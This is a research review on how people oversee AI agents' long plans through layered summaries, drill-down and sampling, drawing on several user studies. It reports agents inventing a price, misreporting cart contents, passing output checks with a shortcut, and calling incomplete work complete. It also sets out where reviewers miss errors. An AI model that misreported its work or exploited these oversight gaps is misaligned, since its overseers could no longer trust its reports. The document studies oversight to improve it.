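The simplest part of drill-down is a link from each sentence of a summary to its source. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that presents a scientific paper as a tree of summaries. GPT-4o turns each paragraph into two to five key points and copies the original words that support each one. The reader can move the cursor to the end of a point to see its source.

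These links help a reader catch false statements but not omissions. In a tree, a link that leads only one level down lets the reader confirm only that one summary agrees with another.

Drill-down also includes expansion in place, which adds detail without taking the reader to a new page. Google's Antigravity instead keeps an agent's plan and task list in separate documents.

*Recursively Expandable Abstracts for Directed Information Retrieval over Scientific Papers* (Fok, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents Qlarify, a tool for expanding a paper's abstract. The reader highlights a phrase, or clicks one that a language model has underlined, and up to three new sentences appear below it. The reader can expand those in the same way. The design follows StretchText, an early hypertext idea in which a short text expands when the reader selects part of it.

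StretchText needed an author to write every level in advance, and a summary tree has the same limitation. Qlarify instead writes each expansion when the reader asks for it, using passages from the full paper. The same method could help with a plan whose lower summaries had all dropped the date for deleting the backups. The director would normally have to go down to the original steps to find the date, but an expansion written from the full plan could put it directly under the top summary.

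However, each expansion is new text and may be wrong. Fok and colleagues checked 120 of them and found 105 entirely accurate. Seven contained incorrect details, and eight reported that the paper lacked details, often because part of the answer was in a table. At that rate, a reader who made 20 expansions would get two or three faulty ones. Nobody in the researchers' interview study explicitly noticed an error. GPT-3.5 wrote the expansions, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. If an expansion of a plan wrongly reported that there was no deletion date, the director might stop looking for one.

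Readers can also ask about part of the summary. Qlarify offers buttons for a definition, more detail or a reason, along with one question the model predicts the reader wants to ask. In a comparison, 12 researchers asked an average of 15 questions with Qlarify and 9.6 with a plain text box. But some found general questions harder to ask in Qlarify, because each question has to start from a phrase already on the page. The director could ask when the IT department deletes the backups, but only if her summary mentions backups. Fok and colleagues recognize that readers also have "latent" needs, meaning details that matter to their goals but they don't know to ask about.

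Easy answers also reduced the time people spent with the source. In the same comparison, participants spent an average of 201 seconds in the full papers when they had Qlarify, and 539 seconds when they had only the abstracts and papers. When 275 people used the tool around a database conference, they made a median of two expansions each and opened the supporting paragraph for 14.8% of expansions. The choice of what to underline strongly influenced what people read, since 80.4% of expansions started from a phrase the model had underlined.

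A program can use flags to deliberately direct the reader to steps that need attention. It repeats each flag on every summary above the step, so the reader can see it from the top. This works only if flags are rare. Suppose a program flags one step in 20, and the flagged steps are scattered at random through the hospital's plan. About 34% of the first-level summaries and 96% of the second-level ones would carry a flag. The director would see warnings on nearly all eight main branches and would still not know where to start. Ranking the flags by severity and giving each one a short reason and a direct link to the step would help.

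### Choosing what to display

An algorithm can also choose what appears each time the reader opens something. *Interactive Data Exploration with Smart Drill-Down (Extended Version)* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) presents such an algorithm for large tables. Its example is a table of 6,000 rows with columns for store, product and region. Ordinary drill-down on the store column would list every store, whereas smart drill-down shows three patterns by default, each of which can combine several columns.

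| Store | Product | Region | Rows | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Bicycles | Any | 200 | 2 |
| Any | Comforters | MA-3 | 600 | 2 |
| Walmart | Any | Any | 1,000 | 1 |

In this example, the weight is the number of columns that the pattern specifies, so more precise patterns count for more. The algorithm looks for the set of patterns with the highest score:

score = sum of (rows that no earlier pattern covers × weight)

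If no row fits two patterns, this set scores 200 × 2 + 600 × 2 + 1,000 × 1 = 2,600. Clicking on Walmart would show three narrower patterns within its 1,000 rows.

Joglekar and colleagues prove that finding the best set of patterns is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm instead starts with the highest-scoring pattern, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the total score most. For three patterns, this guarantees at least 19/27 (about 70%) of the best possible score, provided that the algorithm's limit on weights doesn't exclude any pattern in the best set.

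The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a pattern adds no more to the score when other patterns are already displayed than it would without them. The hospital's two dates don't meet this condition, because each is worth more to the director once she knows the other. The guarantee would therefore not hold for a score that measured how much a set of details improved her decision.

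The scoring also favours common patterns. Suppose a program listed the hospital's 512 steps in a table by department, action and computer system. A pattern covering 200 steps by the IT department would score 200, while one describing only step 418 with all three columns would score 3. Joglekar and colleagues describe their method as complementary to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual cases. An analyst can change the weights, and giving a weight of 1,000 to any pattern that specifies a permanent deletion would bring step 418 to the first screen. But someone would first have to decide that permanent deletions matter, as with a disclosure rule.

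More recent systems use a language model to suggest where to go next. According to *Intelligent Drill-Down* (Zheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), analysts who explore data by hand face too many choices, waste time on unproductive paths, and lose track of the wider context as they go deeper. In the paper's system, a model recommends three directions that should provide new information and fit what the user seems to want, judging by her requests and earlier actions. This saves effort when she knows her goal. But if the director had opened only the steps about costs, such a system might keep recommending those and never lead her to the backups.

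In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) let the agent choose how much detail to give. Their robot explains some parts of its plan only by their purpose and others by the individual actions, based on what it has learned about a human teammate's preferences. That may suit a teammate who needs to follow the work. A principal deciding whether to approve a plan has more reason to want control over which parts are left without detail, especially if the agent gains from approval.

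### Finding one step in 512

Suppose the director is willing to make 20 expansions. She could open the top summary, three of the eight branches beneath it, and 16 of the 24 smaller branches inside those. This would reveal 128 steps, or 25% of the plan, which is the most that 20 expansions can reveal. Reading everything she opened would take her about 64 minutes.

If a flag correctly marked the path to step 418, she would need only three expansions: the top summary, then the branch and smaller branch that contain the step. The next table compares this with searches that have weaker cues. It assumes that she reads every passage she opens, recognizes the problem when she reaches it and then stops.

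| Cues in the summaries | Average expansions | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| A correct flag at each level | 3 | 10 minutes |
| Wording that narrows each choice from eight to two | 5 | 16 minutes |
| No useful cues | 38 | 122 minutes |

Without useful cues, she would do better to read the original steps from the beginning. Reaching a step at an unknown position that way would take her 103 minutes on average, and drill-down would take longer because she would also have to read the summaries. So whether the top summary's wording gives her a reason to open the right branch matters more than whether it includes a given fact.

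Misleading cues can be worse than none. A director worried about patient records would probably start with the branches on clinical work and data quality, and open the one on old equipment last. Flags could also mislead her if they missed step 418 but marked less serious steps elsewhere, because she would have less reason to open a branch without flags.

The averages are also optimistic because they assume that the director keeps going until she finds the step. Someone looking for a known item can do that, but a reviewer doesn't know whether the plan contains a problem. One researcher whom Fok and colleagues interviewed liked being able to keep expanding but found it overwhelming, and worried about missing something by stopping. With a few minutes for the whole decision, the director would have to stop early.

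### Opening steps at random

The director could avoid the problem of misleading cues by ignoring the summaries and reading a random sample of steps. Fifty steps would take her 20 minutes. If *m* of the 512 steps are faulty and she opens *n* of them, her chance of finding at least one fault is:

chance = 1 − C(512 − *m*, *n*) / C(512, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If she opened 50 steps, she would catch a single critical step about 10% of the time, and at least one of ten faulty steps about 65% of the time. She would need to open 487 steps to have a 95% chance of catching the single critical step.

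Random sampling is therefore useful for finding common faults, such as an agent's habit of leaving out safety checks. The agent can't avoid scrutiny by giving a step a dull name, because the name doesn't affect whether the director opens it. But a sample with no faults isn't strong evidence that the plan is safe. Even if 28 steps were faulty, she would find none of them in about one sample in 20.

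A conflict between two branches is much harder to find this way. A random sample of 50 has about a 0.9% chance of including both step 93 and step 418. Choosing 20 expansions at random, in the pattern described above, would reveal both about 4.7% of the time, compared with 25% for each step on its own. She would also have to remember the first date until she reached the second.

Better headings would not solve this, because an accurate description of either branch would sound harmless. To help her, a program would have to detect the conflict and then flag it in the top summary, with links to both steps. Tracing the conflict through the tree would take her five expansions and about 16 minutes of reading, or less if the links went straight to the steps.

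Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, chose not to hide any text, partly because users may not know what they are looking for. Their interface shows tens or hundreds of a model's answers in full, and can highlight words unique to one answer or grey out repeated text. The interface would have worked well for the near-identical readiness statements in TSB's memo. The hospital's 512 steps have less in common, so greying out repetition would save the director little reading.

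### A test with AI readers

Designers use the term "progressive disclosure" for showing a little first and more on request. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, Cochran (2026) tested it with an AI agent as the reader, registering the hypotheses and method before the main runs. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, used a 709-page personal knowledge base to answer 40 questions.

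The original version of the knowledge base had one large index. The fully restructured version added a one-line summary of each page and a search tool that returned short descriptions of the most relevant pages. Cochran also tested two partly restructured versions. The text of the pages was identical in all four versions, so any difference in the results came from how the agent reached the pages.

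Each version was tested on the same questions under three conditions: the agent followed a fixed procedure, searched freely, or received the index or search results in its instructions. Two runs of each combination gave 960 answers, which GPT-5 graded from 0 to 8 without being told which version had produced them.

| | Original version | Fully restructured version |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 6.30 | 6.32 |
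| Quality on questions that needed facts from many pages | 5.70 | 5.37 |
| Pages cited per answer | 6.10 | 4.22 |

Overall quality stayed within the margin that Cochran had set in advance, and the cost per answer fell by 30%, 34% and 58% in the three conditions. A pilot study showed that the agent never loaded the index, but guessed from the question where the right page would be and went straight there. The saving therefore didn't come from sparing the agent that step, as Cochran had intended when designing the new version.

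The restructured version also had some small losses that don't show in the average. It scored 0.18 lower on correctness and completeness combined, out of 4 points, but better citations and less padding made up for this in the total. When the agent received the index or search results in its instructions, the restructured version scored 0.39 lower on overall quality. This could be due to chance, but Cochran could not rule out a loss larger than the accepted margin.

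The grading was less reliable than planned. Cochran graded 144 answers by hand, and agreement with GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.23, far below the required 0.60. The two disagreed mostly about citations and padding. They gave the same score for correctness 85% of the time, so the losses in correctness and completeness are probably more trustworthy than the overall average.

The experiment doesn't show that progressive disclosure would work as well for people approving plans. The agent always had a question, and the question's wording often revealed where to look. The director has only the general question of whether anything in the plan should stop her from approving it. Her task is probably closest to the experiment's questions that needed facts from many pages, on which the restructured version did worse. She may also get tired or bored after two expansions, which an AI agent doesn't. Cochran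 leaves tests with human users to future work.

Zhang and colleagues tested *TreeReader* with only five people, who on average rated it above an ordinary PDF reader for finding information. Some still had difficulty retrieving specific details, although they could see all the questions from the start.

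## Whether reviewers find the errors that matter

Reviewers can approve a bad plan even when the fact that shows it is bad is on the screen or one click away. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants, of how well people catch a web-browsing agent's mistakes.

The agent ran in Magentic-UI, an interface that resembles a small summary tree. The user first sees the agent's plan as a list of steps and can edit it before work starts. As the agent works, a log of its actions appears under each step. Collapsing a step replaces those actions with a short summary, and icons in the log open screenshots of the browser.

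### An estimated price and an unticked box

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website, and work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

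The participants could change the plan, take over the browser and try again, but they still ended with a wrong result in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

The most common fault in the aquarium task was an invented number. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

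The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. The aquarium's website offers a resident price only to visitors who tick a box, and the agent left the box unticked. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. But for a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. It seems to have made whichever assumption was easiest on each website.

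Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't count the residency assumption as an error unless the participant had asked for something different. But the assumption changed the price, and a family living in Seattle would want to know about it. Reading the plan more carefully might not have helped, because the researchers found that many such choices arise only while the agent is working.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Even a faithful summary of that log could have been wrong about the order.

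### Three ways to condense the same log

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays and tested them with 12 people, eight of whom had been in the first study. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions.

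Each person used each display to judge three finished answers, two wrong and one right. The full log was always available beside the display.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

These results suggest that a list of requirements and assumptions is more useful to a reviewer than an outline of the process. But the percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own questions, so the specification may have had easier ones.

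The scoring also differed between displays. Reviewers could reply that they had insufficient information, and the researchers accepted this as correct for both of the wrong answers in the citation display, but for only one of the two in each of the other displays.

People using the specification also took about a third longer and consulted the full log more often, eight times in all compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra reading.

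### Quicker reviews and misplaced confidence

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new participants checked four answers with this interface and another four with a version of the original interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

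The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in units of the usual spread among individual results:

*g* = *J* × (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

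For example, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average with the old interface and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, or about 0.85 after the correction.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
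| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the reviewer caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the reviewer accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The improvement in accuracy is two judgements out of 48, and neither involved catching an error. The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

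The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people who accepted an answer were much more confident on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 when it was right and 4.82 when it was wrong, so reviewers could no longer use their own doubts to tell which approvals needed a second look.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. They prepared the displays by hand, following the agent's log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A real system that relied on the agent's account would have the same fault.

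All of these effects are uncertain. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. That comparison uses 11 judgements with each interface, some by the same person. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Everyone in the three studies worked for a large technology company and had used AI agents before, so the results may not apply to a hospital director.

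### When the steps look reasonable

In the comparison of the three displays, the most common reason people gave for accepting wrong answers was that the agent's process seemed sensible. One participant wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and thought they could have followed a similar one, while others called the agent's steps logical. This reasoning is especially risky with a flowchart, which shows little besides the process.

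A sensible outline can hide bad execution. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent went to a suitable page but didn't scroll down to the appetizer section. The summary "Search the site for tuna appetizers" would have been accurate and wouldn't have worried a reader.

The evidence attached to an answer could mislead people in the same way. Some accepted a wrong answer because every requirement they could think of had a screenshot beside it, though they hadn't always opened every screenshot. Others checked whatever was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

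Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data Society in July 2026, describes the opposite mistake, in which a good result hides a bad process. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine analyses. In one test, the agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group.

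The agent used a single fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work. On other data, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

Reading everything isn't a practical remedy. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, or about 36 minutes of reading at the hospital director's speed.

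Another check in the same laboratory was very short. When an agent had to classify a fly's leg movements, the lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so if the two lines didn't, he knew at once that something was wrong with the data. The check worked because he knew what a correct graph should look like. But it would miss some errors, because the graph would still look plausible if the agent shifted every label by one video frame.

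### Looking closer only after a warning

Drill-down is useful only if people open the details. Several participants in the first Microsoft study focused on the final answer, and some checked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. One said they started with the high-level summary and clicked into it "if I see signs of inaccuracy". This saves time, but it is a poor way to catch omissions, because a summary that leaves out a problem contains no sign of it.

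Reviewers don't always act on a warning either. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust the answer anyway.

The specification partly solved the problem by giving people specific things to question. Listing the assumption about residency, for example, shows a reader that there was a choice. Participants liked seeing the assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But two people in the final study worried that a display listing few or no assumptions had probably left some out. Someone still has to identify the assumptions, and a program could miss the important one.

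Participants also found it hard to judge whether the agent had searched thoroughly. In the final study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough on at least one task. One explained that they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. A reviewer checking whether a plan has considered every use of some backups faces the same difficulty.

### Criteria that change during the review

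Many participants started without a fixed idea of a correct result. Some added items to their order after seeing the menu, and others changed the format they wanted once the agent had produced something. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of the six relevant recipes and decided that five was probably enough.

In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied from day to day, which the original question hadn't mentioned. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. All three choices are defensible, but each would give a different saving, which complicates the search for errors.

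People often change their minds in this way because they have learned something, as in the earlier example of the clinics' closed phone lines. But a summary written to answer a principal's original questions can then be incomplete by the time she finishes reading it. A short summary may also leave out the fact that would have changed her mind.

Reviewers are also harder to test on plans that one competent reviewer would approve and another would amend. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues limited their second and third studies to questions with a definite answer, so we learn little about such plans from those studies.

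### Approving plans before they run

In the studies described so far, people mostly judged finished work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans. It analysed how 248 people, recruited online, worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan with up to three levels of steps and then carried it out in a simulation. Of the participants, 121 could edit the plans before the agent carried them out, and 104 of these changed at least one plan.

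Three of the plans contained flaws. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result. They saw the full text, not a summary that could have left out the flaws.

These figures overstate how careless people were. He et al. scored trust against experts' ratings of the plan, but a plan with a lower rating could still work. The flawed plan for the credit card task succeeded more than 70% of the time for this group, so trusting it was often justified.

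The clearest failure was a currency task that required two exchanges. The agent's plan put both into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. The introductory tutorial had explained this limit, yet 80–89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. Those who could edit it had a button for splitting steps, but only 10–13% of them ended up with a correct result.

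Editing could also make a good plan worse. The agent's plan for setting an alarm was correct, and 89–95% of people who left it alone got the right result, compared with 75–82% of those who could edit it. Letting reviewers edit a plan therefore doesn't guarantee a better one, particularly if they feel they ought to change something.

The agent also failed when the plan was correct. In a task about a trip to Japan, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in only 6% of cases when people controlled neither the plan nor its execution. The success rate rose to 22–23% when they could check each action.

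The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and an agent on a current model would probably avoid some of these mistakes. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people considered risky, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from that of the stakes. But the plans were short, and most people still missed a flaw that was certain to cause failure. The hospital's 512 steps would be much harder to check.

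There is some evidence that people pay more attention to plans than to what follows. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a short script. Three read the plan carefully and one skimmed it. Once the agent started working, two looked away from the screen. One participant, faced with the results, made the comment in the title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

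Four people are too few to establish a general pattern, and an observer was in the room, which may have encouraged them to read. If the pattern holds, approval before work starts is a good time to draw someone's attention to a decision. But the engineers lost interest when there was more text to read, and a very long plan might have the same effect.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automated checks but contained a defect planted for participants to find. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

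Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

How often people fixed a defect depended heavily on the defect. They fixed 75% of the defects in one task and only 8% in another. A single detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether people will catch the errors in the next plan, since it may contain either kind.

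Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. More time may have helped them notice it, but fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers are better.

Skill in the subject mattered more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't. This suggests showing the part of the plan about reconciling records to someone who knows how the hospital uses those records.

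Participants may also have been more alert just after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because the groups contained 12 and six people and the tasks differed. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just approved several sound plans is less likely to notice a bad one.

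Developers also treat passed tests as proof outside the laboratory. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect supervision, and one of their shortcuts was to accept test results as a guarantee that code was correct. This shortcut lets through the kind of defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted in their experiment.

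Shortcuts are hard for reviewers to avoid when an agent does a lot of work. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) chose how closely to supervise agents based on risk, task complexity, trust in the agent and available time. One felt that following an agent too closely would turn a user into its maintainer. Adjusting attention to risk is sensible, but a reviewer who has only a summary has to judge the risk from it.

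Plausible errors are common enough to matter. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 39% of developers said agents often produced plausible but incorrect output, and 41% said they often found missing or broken parts in work the agent had reported as complete. Still, 83% said agents reduced their workload.

### The missing comparison

Some of these results favour layered summaries. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted an overview they could expand, and the specification had the best error-finding rate of the three condensed displays. The final interface saved a little time without causing people to miss more errors. In the earlier OpenAI experiment with critiques, people found more of the flaws hidden in summaries when a model helped them.

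None of the studies in this section compared the three main ways to present a long plan: the full text, a fixed summary, and a summary that the reviewer can expand. To find out which works best, researchers would need to plant details that should change the decision, then give every reviewer the same amount of time.

Equal time matters because the displays use it so differently. In ten minutes, the hospital's director can read 2,000 words.

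| Presentation | What she can read in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Full plan | 25 of the 512 steps |
| Fixed summary | The whole plan at about a twentieth of its length |
| Expandable summary | The top summary and three expansions, ending at eight original steps |

A reviewer with the full plan might do better by skimming or searching for words such as "delete". The fixed summary covers the most material, but its reader can't check anything in it. A reviewer with the expandable summary could reach the backup deletion if she chose the right branch each time. These figures alone don't show which reviewer would make the best decision.

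The planted details should include single facts, such as an unexpected payment, and pairs of facts that are dangerous only together, such as the hospital's two dates. Many of the plans should contain no serious problem, so that participants can't score well by rejecting everything. Participants should also be free to amend a plan, as real reviewers are, and the researchers should count both useful and harmful amendments.

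If the researchers record only the final decision, they won't know why a reviewer approved a bad plan. The summarizer may have omitted an important detail, the reviewer may never have opened the passage that contained it, or she may have read it without seeing why it mattered. A better summary would help in the first case, and a better cue to open the passage would help in the second. In the third, the program would have to explain what depends on the detail. The researchers could distinguish these cases by recording what appeared on each reviewer's screen and asking her afterwards what she had noticed.

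Experimenters would also need to show that each detail affects the decisions of the people taking part, whose standards may differ or change as they read. They could tell a separate group about the detail at the start and see whether that group decides differently. This is safer than asking the original reviewers whether they would have changed their minds, since people who have just learned of a mistake may overestimate how well they would have handled it.

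Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the Microsoft studies. Suppose reviewers catch 54% of the planted problems with one presentation, as they did with both Microsoft interfaces, and 70% with another. If each person judges one flawed plan, the researchers would need about 140 people per presentation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing all three presentations would take about 420 people. He and colleagues recruited 347 people online before exclusions, but professionals who approve hospital plans would be much harder to find.
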